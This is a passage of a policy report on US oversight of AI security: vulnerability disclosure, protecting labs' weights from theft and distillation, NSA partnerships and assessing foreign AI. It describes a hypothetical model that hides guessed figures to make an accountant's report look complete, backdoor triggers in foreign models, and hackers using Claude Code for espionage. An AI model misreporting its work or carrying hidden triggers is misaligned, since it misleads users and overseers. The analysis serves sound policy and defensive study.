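The government has long dealt with this conflict. In the early 2000s the NSA's director alone decided whether to disclose a flaw or keep it, according to OODA Loop. Officials then developed the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together. The public learned of the process in 2016. That year a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that appeared to come from the NSA. According to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the tools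 exploited flaws in security products that many American businesses relied on, made by companies such as Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

Under the charter, an agency must submit any flaw it learns of that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA runs the secretariat, which passes the case to the other agencies. They have five working days to object to the submitting agency's recommendation. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how widely the software is used, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and what intelligence the United States would give up by disclosing it. Each year the board reviews the flaws that have been kept secret. The departments behind Gold Eagle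 (the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War) all have seats on the board, so they already debate such questions there.

This process was built to handle small numbers of flaws. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated that the NSA had a stock of only dozens, Fortune (2016) reported from a hacker conference. The government later disclosed that it had released 39 flaws through the process in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic's ledger grew by more than 39 flaws every two days on average.

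Very little is public about how the process applies to flaws found by AI. The charter makes no exception for them, so a flaw that an NSA analyst finds using Mythos should go to the other agencies for review, like any other flaw. The rules are less clear for a flaw that a company reports to Gold Eagle. The charter exempts flaws that researchers find and mean to disclose quickly, which would cover most such reports. But the exemption only means the agencies don't have to vote on disclosure, and it does not stop the NSA from using the flaw while the maintainer works on a patch. Neither EO 14409 nor the White House's launch statement mentions the process.

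The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may offer more protection. It lists the purposes for which federal agencies can use information that companies share under it, and these are mostly defensive or related to serious crimes. Foreign espionage is not on the list. But the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and a company would have to be sure that the law covered its report.

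The conflict probably matters little for a flaw that the maintainer will fix in two weeks, since the NSA is unlikely to build an operation on it. The agency also does not need Gold Eagle as a source, because it can run powerful models itself and has experimented with using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. But many flaws in the ledger have gone unpatched for much longer. Suspicion alone could also do harm, because a maintainer in Berlin or São Paulo who thinks the NSA reads the reports may prefer not to involve the American government.

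AI also weakens the argument for keeping some flaws secret. The NSA has traditionally been most willing to keep those that it thought nobody else could find or use. Suppose that others have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. Their chance of finding it within a year is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 15%, the yearly chance rises to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but better models surely do raise the chance for flaws that a commercial model can find. A secret that rivals will probably discover within a year is worth less and endangers more people at home. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because of the coming surge in flaws.

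Someone at the NSA might reply that disclosing one more flaw makes nobody noticeably safer when models are finding thousands. The argument is reasonable for an obscure program but weak for a web browser or a hospital's imaging software.

The think tank Third Way was already asking for more transparency and accountability in the process under Biden. A short published rule would resolve most of the worry about Gold Eagle. It would bar every agency from using reports for offensive operations and require the clearinghouse to record everyone who opens each one. The NSA would lose little by agreeing, given what it can find on its own.

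### Criticisms and results so far

Some critics think the government should not run a clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing "a great job" without one. The Linux Foundation has set up a programme called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard has launched Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorganChase. The Internet Governance Project (2026) also prefers decentralised, industry-led disclosure and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a model. It warns that a state clearinghouse encourages groupthink and lets officials see into companies' proprietary systems.

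Glasswing's record suggests that private efforts are good at finding flaws but poor at getting them fixed. The government can also contribute knowledge that companies cannot, about which flaws foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to want. Lorenc, who is promoting a rival programme, still thinks that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important job for the government. He expects the various schemes to coexist, with some kind of flowchart showing whom to tell first.

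The Treasury's leadership is harder to defend. Moussouris points out that researchers and maintainers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither the relationships nor the mission. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned to warn people about flaws. CISA and the institute seem to do most of the daily work, so the Treasury's formal leadership may matter less than whether anyone pays for more analysts.

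A large store of unpatched flaws will also attract hackers. Moussouris points out that they could attack one database holding the bugs of a thousand software projects instead of attacking each project separately. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the technical details once the maintainer has them, and by keeping the most serious reports off any system connected to the internet. Either measure would slow the sharing that Gold Eagle is supposed to speed up.

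Companies also worry about being sued. The 2015 law shields them from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, and a senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, says that firms may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet unless they know they are protected. If the law lapsed, participants could still sign confidentiality agreements, as Wiley's lawyers suggest, but these cannot protect a company from lawsuits by people who never signed them.

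The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws. No figures are on record for how many reports it has received or how many patches followed. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to establish a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful measure would be the typical time from report to installed patch, compared with the time for flaws that never went through the clearinghouse. To be fair, the comparison would have to match flaws of similar severity, because Gold Eagle will tend to receive the most serious ones, which maintainers would hurry to fix anyway.

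## Protecting AI companies from theft and espionage

In a statement on 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Theft would undo much of the oversight that the June directives set up, because the government gains little by testing a model and helping to choose its first users if a foreign service can copy the model from its developer.

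### What a foreign service would want

A thief gains the most by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill a terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, and somebody may notice. Text takes up very little space, so a tight limit can still leave room for the model's replies to customers.

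Training methods are much smaller than model weights, so limiting outgoing network traffic does not protect them. A better way of preparing data might fit on two pages, or in the memory of an engineer who moves to a rival. The company has to restrict who knows the whole method and watch for employees whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted. It can never do this perfectly, because researchers talk to each other and change jobs legally. Stolen methods may also stay useful for longer than stolen weights, since the thief can use them to build the next model.

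A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation. The rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company cannot keep its model's answers secret, because it sells them, so it has to work out which customers are collecting them for a rival.

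AI companies have difficulty detecting a rival that collects a model's answers through many accounts. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by Lawfare, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. If a rival spread five million questions over 25,000 accounts in a month, each account would send 200, or fewer than seven a day, and would look like an ordinary customer's. The company could find the campaign only by noticing what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or similar questions.

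### The accusations against Chinese companies

In the April memo, science adviser Michael Kratsios blamed "industrial-scale" distillation mainly on entities in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

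On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a much more detailed account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and says they all acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The six companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model that American and British testers examined in July.

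The complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic support the general accusation, and the tactics are specific enough for a company to look for. But the agencies published hardly any of their evidence, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. This may be a drafting mistake, since DeepSeek continued to update its own models.

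The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, a claim that is hard to judge from the published figures. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, and ten billion tokens would be only 0.1% of ten trillion. But developers use this kind of data late in training, where a small amount can have a large effect, so the low share does not disprove the claim.

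Distillation matters for safety as well as trade because a rival can choose which of a model's answers to train on, copying its coding skill but leaving out its refusals. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the rise of distillation among the reasons today's hacking models pose a credible risk to infrastructure.

### The help on offer

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the DNI and the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The White House lists several kinds of help that these partnerships "may" include but guarantees none. It does not specify what companies must disclose in return, though each kind of help would require some disclosure.

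Threat intelligence is the most distinctive help the government can offer AI companies. A company sees attacks only on its own network, while the NSA intercepts foreign communications and may learn of a spy service's attack before it begins. To give a useful warning, the NSA needs to know which software, suppliers and internet addresses the company relies on, and what intrusions the company has already seen. The company also needs employees with security clearances, or it may get only a vague warning.

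In a joint red-team exercise, friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The NSA employs people who break into well-defended foreign networks, and few companies can hire anyone with that experience. The company has to let them study its defences, and an attacker could use the final report to break in. Before agreeing, a sensible company would settle who keeps the report and whether the NSA may use any new software flaws it finds.

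Personnel vetting is probably the most sensitive item. An employer can check references and criminal records, but federal agencies also have clearance files, visa records and counterintelligence reports, which might show that an applicant has an undisclosed tie to a foreign service. Nextgov/FCW reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. To use the government's records, a company would have to hand over names and roles, and officials would learn who knows its most important secrets. Its employees would also lose some privacy.

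Vetting mistakes can also be hard to correct. If officials advise against hiring someone because of secret evidence, neither the applicant nor the company can check it. AI companies employ many researchers born abroad, and a cautious official may treat family in China as a reason for suspicion. A company that turned these people away would lose talent to the competitors it fears. Vetting at hiring also does little about employees who become disillusioned or are blackmailed by a foreign service years later.

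The White House limits joint research to security work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Suitable projects would include hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while a model is running, and protection against side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from clues such as a machine's power use. The government can contribute secure laboratories and knowledge of undisclosed attacks. An AI company would have to show how its computers run the model, and officials might classify some of the results.

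Data centres need physical security as well as cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Iranian drones have attacked data centres owned by Amazon. Military and intelligence agencies have long experience of guarding secret buildings and checking equipment for tampering. To advise on a data centre, they need its floor plans, details of its power supply and a list of its suppliers. AI developers often rent their computers from cloud companies, so the owner of the building may also have to agree to share this information.

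The information that AI companies share with the government would itself be worth stealing. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the DNI's office. Companies would be safer letting government experts examine the most sensitive material on company premises, without taking copies.

### What the agencies have delivered

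The partnerships were due by 3 October 2026. The clearest public evidence that they exist is the NSA's statement in December that it was "collaborating with the labs" to defend against foreign services. It is not publicly known which companies take part, or whether anyone has received vetting or a red-team exercise.

The NSA set up the AI Security Center in September 2023, and officials hoped to work with leading AI companies to stop foreign states from stealing the companies' advances, according to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) expected the work to resemble the NSA's cooperation with cybersecurity firms against foreign hackers. In December 2024, Congress gave the center a legal basis and barred the NSA from closing it for at least three years.

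Its published guidance has mostly been for organisations that use AI. The first unclassified document, from 2024, covered how to deploy AI systems securely. The NSA lists joint guidance on protecting AI data from May 2025 and on using AI in industrial equipment from December 2025. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) joined Australian and other agencies in advising organisations on adopting AI agents. This advice is useful to a power company that buys a model, but it was not written for a developer protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service. The September advisory on distillation is more relevant to developers.

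That advisory also partly fulfils the promises Kratsios made in the April memo. According to Security Management, he promised to share information about distillation, help companies coordinate against it and develop best practices with them. Lawfare found those commitments underwhelming, but by September the agencies had at least named the companies they suspected and recommended specific defences. These include watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

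The AI Security Center has had to do this work during a reorganisation. It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, after the term Trump adopted for AI in September. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the term as an attempt at rebranding. Also in September, the NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that staff had 30 days to make the changes, and that nobody could say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the AI Security Center is based. The 30 days ended at about the time the partnerships were due.

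Trust may be a bigger obstacle. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA made its December statement after reports that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, and that AI companies had paused such work under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. But DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. VandeHei compares the NSA's dealings with the companies to "a secret regulatory regime".

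A company that lets NSA experts review its security may worry that they will also report on its research. NSPM-11 gives companies another reason to be careful, because in section 3(b) the White House tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense would recognise this provision from the government's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a company covered by this rule could still receive warnings. The NSA could reassure companies more by promising in writing that its security advisers will not pass what they see to the officials who test or buy models.

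### The AI security playbook

Before the White House acted, some members of Congress wanted the NSA to do more for developers. In June 2025 they proposed an "AI Security Playbook" in the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*. The bill would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to visit developers' facilities, interview experts and work out how to protect the most dangerous models. Its definition of theft covered weights, core insights about training and the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would probably include distillation. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored a Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*.

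The bill did not become law. Congress instead put a shorter requirement into the annual defence act of December 2025, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*.

| | Playbook bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves | Foreign states and other well-resourced groups | Foreign states |
| Deadline | First report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Publication | Must include a public version | The NSA Director may keep the guidance classified |
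| Staff vetting | Part of a study of highly secure AI development | Not mentioned |
| Government involvement in building AI | The NSA must study when security would require it | Not mentioned |

The lack of a deadline in section 6601 matters most. Under the playbook bill's timetable, a law passed on 18 December 2025 would have required a final report by mid-September 2026. No guidance under section 6601 is publicly known, but the NSA has not broken the law by delaying. The section's narrower description of the thieves could also leave a gap, because the agencies blame distillation on companies and say only that the Chinese government probably knew. Section 6601 does add sabotage, which the playbook bill left out, and a foreign intelligence service that secretly alters a model may do more damage than one that copies it.

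Guidance of either kind would be voluntary for developers. Section 1513 of the same defence act gives the government more leverage by ordering the creation of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, explains that these standards will become conditions of the relevant contracts. A developer could still avoid them by not selling to the military. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that this leaves too much to the developers, and that the government should treat their security as a national responsibility.

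### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

CISA helped write the distillation advisory but has no stated role in the section 4(c) partnerships. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government add AI to the 16 sectors it recognises as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the new sector's cybersecurity. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres, AI chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

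Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue in their proposal that many other sectors now depend on a few models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA was the natural choice because it already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across departments.

Designation would give AI companies higher priority when agencies decide whom to help. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said that it marks an industry as part of a function that the country's people and economy depend on. Johnson explains that designation also gives companies access to services that are often free, including incident response, security software, tailored threat intelligence and CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation tools. Designation alone would not let CISA give AI companies orders.

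Hayden expects that frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, but thinks they might fit into an existing sector such as information technology. The space and cloud computing industries have also asked for their own designations, and if every important industry gets one, the label will no longer help agencies set priorities. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over who leads, since Commerce and the Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy under Trump. Another practical objection is that CISA has lost about a third of its staff, so assigning analysts to rich AI companies would leave fewer for hospitals and water utilities.

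The proposal makes more sense as protection against disruption than against theft. If an attack shut down a model that thousands of businesses use, CISA would be well placed to warn them and coordinate the recovery. But CISA knows much less about foreign spies than the NSA or the FBI, and a leading AI developer can afford its own security software. Companies worried about theft would gain more from a working version of the partnerships that the White House has already ordered.

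### A secure model that misleads its users

Even perfect protection against theft and sabotage would not make a model honest. Suppose nobody has copied or altered a model's weights, every employee is loyal, and the service never fails. An accountant asks the model to add up a year of invoices, but it cannot open some of the files. The model has learned to produce reports that look complete because people rated them higher during training, so it guesses the missing amounts and presents the total without mentioning the guesses.

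A model with a fault caused by its developer's own training can still meet every part of the White House's definition of AI security. Its confidentiality and availability are intact, and so is its integrity, because the model is exactly the one the developer made. An NSA red team could spend a month trying to steal the model without finding the fault.

Official definitions can blur this distinction. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which could be read to include misleading an accountant, but the practices it describes are meant to protect systems against "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". In NSPM-11, the White House uses a separate word, "steerability", for the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives.

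A security measure can make a model less honest. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The company would then alter its answers to 22,500 distillers and about 100,000 honest customers, who would not know that their answers were worse. If it openly blocked suspicious accounts instead, honest customers could complain, but distillers would also learn that they had been detected and could open new accounts.

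## Assessing AI threats from abroad

Studying foreign AI is closer to the intelligence agencies' ordinary work than anything else they contribute to AI oversight. The agencies tell officials what other countries are building, how those countries want to use it, and how sure anyone can be of either. Officials need this information to judge, for example, how long American hospitals and banks have to repair their software before a hostile government has an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

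### How an intelligence assessment is made

An assessment starts with a question, such as "Will a Chinese developer have a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview by next summer?" The question may come from a policymaker or from the agencies' own priorities. The agencies then collect information. The NSA might intercept messages between engineers, the CIA might have a source in a ministry, and satellites can photograph a data centre and the power lines that supply it. Analysts also use public material, including AI research papers and models that anyone can download. They decide how far to trust each item, compare the explanations that fit the evidence, and write a judgement.

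The rules for this work are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence.) Analysts must separate facts from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and keep policy preferences out of their conclusions. To express likelihood, they have to use one of these terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
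|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Readers may be surprised that an event analysts call "unlikely" can have a 44% chance of happening. If analysts use "likely" correctly, 20 to 45 of every 100 events they call likely will not happen, so one failed forecast doesn't show that they were wrong. "Could" and "may" do not appear in the table, and readers learn very little about likelihood from a sentence that relies on them.

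Confidence is a separate matter. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes how good the analyst's evidence and reasoning are. Suppose an analyst has a single source who says that a Chinese laboratory is about to finish a powerful model. The analyst thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the source is reliable. If so, the claim is 90% likely to be true, and if not, it is only 30% likely. The overall probability is

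2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7, or 70%.

Two analysts may each give a forecast a 70% probability, the first relying on one source and the second on satellite photographs, purchase records and several independent sources. Both would write "likely", but the first should express low confidence and the second high confidence. If the first analyst's source turns out to be a fraud, that estimate drops to 30%, whereas losing any one source would barely change the second analyst's estimate. An official deciding whether to spend a billion dollars based on the forecast would want to know the analyst's confidence as well as the probability.

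ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. According to a National Intelligence University paper, the 2007 version of ODNI's directive required analysts to give a confidence level but did not define the levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. The current version describes what confidence should rest on but still doesn't define "high" or "low", so the analyst's stated reasons are more useful than the label.

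### AI in the Annual Threat Assessment

Most assessments are secret. The main public one is the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires and which focuses on the coming year. In the latest edition, from March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the United States' most capable competitor. It says China is spreading AI at home and abroad using a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. It also says that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that AI could help design weapons and affect cyber attack and defence.

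A year earlier, ODNI (2025) treated AI mostly as part of the chapter on China. In 2026 AI got its own section, which opens a technology chapter placed before the chapters on individual countries. The new section is broader but less specific about threats. In 2025 the agencies judged that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. They also described pro-China accounts that had used AI-generated news anchors to divide Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the new edition leaves out disinformation. The agencies did not report any evidence that China had lost interest in such campaigns.

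The assessment also became vaguer about hacking. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese campaigns against American infrastructure and telephone networks. The 2026 section on cyber threats names neither and does not mention AI. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) criticises the agencies for understating cyber risks. Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, was more direct when she presented the assessment to the Senate, saying that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Her example was an extortion operation in August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. It closely matches a case Anthropic disclosed that month, so the DNI's best public example probably came from a company.

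The agencies also wrote that it is essential for humans to keep control of the machines. This is advice rather than an assessment, because a senator cannot learn from it how likely a loss of control is, where it might happen or what an early sign would look like.

The assessment used information available up to 14 March 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 24 days later.

### China's aim for 2030

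In their 2026 assessment, the agencies wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030", a short judgement that leaves a lot open. The year before, they wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy designed to do this.

Both versions are claims about what China wants. The 95–99% implied by "almost certainly" was the chance that the strategy exists, not the chance that it would succeed. The 2026 version has no term of likelihood, which makes it sound like an established fact. The analysts may have decided that the point was no longer in doubt, or an editor may have wanted a shorter sentence. ODNI's standards call for analysts to explain changes in their major judgements, but the AI section does not explain this one.

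"Leader" is also ambiguous, since it could mean having the most capable model, the most users, the best chips or the most effective military AI. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. China could therefore lead in use even if its best model still trailed America's.

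Some of the evidence for the judgement is public. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The House investigators add that the Chinese state uses policy and money to support the free distribution of open-weight models, in order to make other countries dependent on them. Secret evidence, such as internal budgets, orders to companies, or intercepted conversations about what happens if officials miss the 2030 date, could show how seriously they take it.

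Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* offers another plausible reading, arguing that limits on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. On that view, Beijing may care more about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices than about having the world's most capable model.

To choose between these readings, analysts need evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking the two are equally likely. News of more government money for AI would be expected either way, so it should leave the estimate at 50%. A secret order reserving the best chips for two or three leading laboratories might be four times as likely if Beijing mainly wants the most capable model. Learning of such an order would move the odds of that reading from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. An order to spread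 those chips among hundreds of factories and local governments would lower the estimate.

The judgement that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 would look wrong if internal documents showed that Chinese officials regarded the date as a slogan, or if Chinese leaders refused to pay for the computing power that leadership would require. China's failure to overtake the United States by then would not disprove it, since countries often miss their targets. The published judgement would be much easier to check if the agencies had said what kind of leadership they meant and which signs they were watching for.

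### The order to study foreign AI

In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the White House told the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on the foreign AI "technology stack", and on how foreigners use AI and the policies they govern it with. The memorandum defines the stack as everything from chips, servers and cloud services through data and models to security measures and finished applications. The secretary of state is to draw up a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. Several neighbouring tasks in the memorandum have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but this one has none, and nothing in it requires the DNI to publish anything.

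Chips are a good subject for secret intelligence collection. In 2025 the agencies judged that China could make advanced 7-nanometre chips with older equipment but would struggle to produce good ones in large numbers. Whether that is still true depends heavily on yield, the share of chips that work. A factory that makes a million chips a year gets 300,000 usable ones at a yield of 30% and 600,000 at 60%. The factory looks the same from a satellite at either yield, and the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate. A source on the production line or an intercepted complaint from a customer could reveal the real figure.

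The foreign models the agencies would most like to know about are those that nobody outside the developer has seen, including versions built for the Chinese military. How models are used abroad also matters, because a model that is harmless in a shopping app may be dangerous when a hacking unit uses it. The agencies' normal methods work well for tracking these uses, since they already watch foreign armies and intelligence services.

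The part about policy is harder to interpret. It covers foreign AI rules that threaten America's "economic security" and "strategic competitiveness", and the section does not mention China. Chinese rules that make companies share models with the army clearly fit. On a literal reading, a European law that makes American models more expensive to sell might fit too. The administration does see foreign regulation as a problem, since the NIST page on CAISI lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments among the centre's tasks. Studying European law would leave analysts less time for Chinese chip factories.

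This economic emphasis will probably last. In July 2026, Trump's nominee for DNI said that economic security was inseparable from national security and that the agencies must focus more on China's economic challenge and AI, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026).

### Secret collection and public testing

When anyone can download a foreign model, a simpler way to find out what it can do is to test it. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on rented American computers and tested it on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It published the results on 1 May. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that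 it was running the model properly.

DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. The gap between V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | What the model does | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers hard science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
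| PortBench (not public) | Rewrites programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

The first two tests are public and well known, so developers may have trained on the questions. CAISI built the other two. PortBench is probably the fairer comparison, since no developer could have seen its tasks. The hacking score for V4 is a little less certain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

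To combine the tests, CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method reduces each model to a single number, so it doesn't show that V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

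Spying probably would not have produced a better answer to the same question. A spy who stole DeepSeek's internal scores might have obtained the same flattering numbers that the company later published. CAISI's method is also open to inspection, so a Chinese engineer who thinks the test was unfair can say exactly why.

Public testing has limits. CAISI needs a copy of the model, so it cannot test one that is still in training or that the Chinese military keeps to itself. A test of what a model can do also does not show what Beijing intends to do with it. Public measurements also differ. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI tested the hacking skills of V4 and GLM-5.2 and concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk in 2026. CAISI's eight-month figure is an average over five fields, so the two results can both be right.

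Testing foreign models and gathering intelligence on their developers are most useful together. The House Homeland Security Committee warns, in a report with a classified annex, that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ from those of American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The clearest case would be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user enters a secret trigger. If the trigger were three particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers. A tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. If a source inside the company supplied the words, the tester would need only one test, which anyone could then repeat without learning who the source was.

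CAISI already has the job of looking for backdoors in foreign models, which makes sense provided the intelligence agencies' warnings reach its testers. If the agencies know that a widely used model has a hidden fault but report it only in a classified annex, the businesses using the model are no safer.

### The hacking operation of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to carry out an espionage campaign. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the tool automated 80–90% of the work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. They broke into a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

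Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the investigation to the company's Threat Intelligence team, which looks into misuse of its models. No intelligence agency has publicly claimed to have noticed the operation first. Anthropic was well placed to notice it because the hackers were sending their instructions to its computers. An agency watching a victim's network might have seen fast, competent hacking without knowing that a model was doing most of it.

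Each of those involved could see a different part of such an operation:

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Instructions to the model, the model's replies, account and payment details | Who gave the hackers their orders, what happened to the stolen data |
| A victim | Activity on its own network, missing files | The other victims, the use of AI |
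| An intelligence agency | Foreign communications, earlier operations by the same people | The hackers' conversations with the model, unless the company shares them |

Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Under ODNI's analytic standards, that phrase would describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely the attribution is to be correct. Companies do not have to follow those standards, and most readers probably took the phrase to mean "almost certainly".

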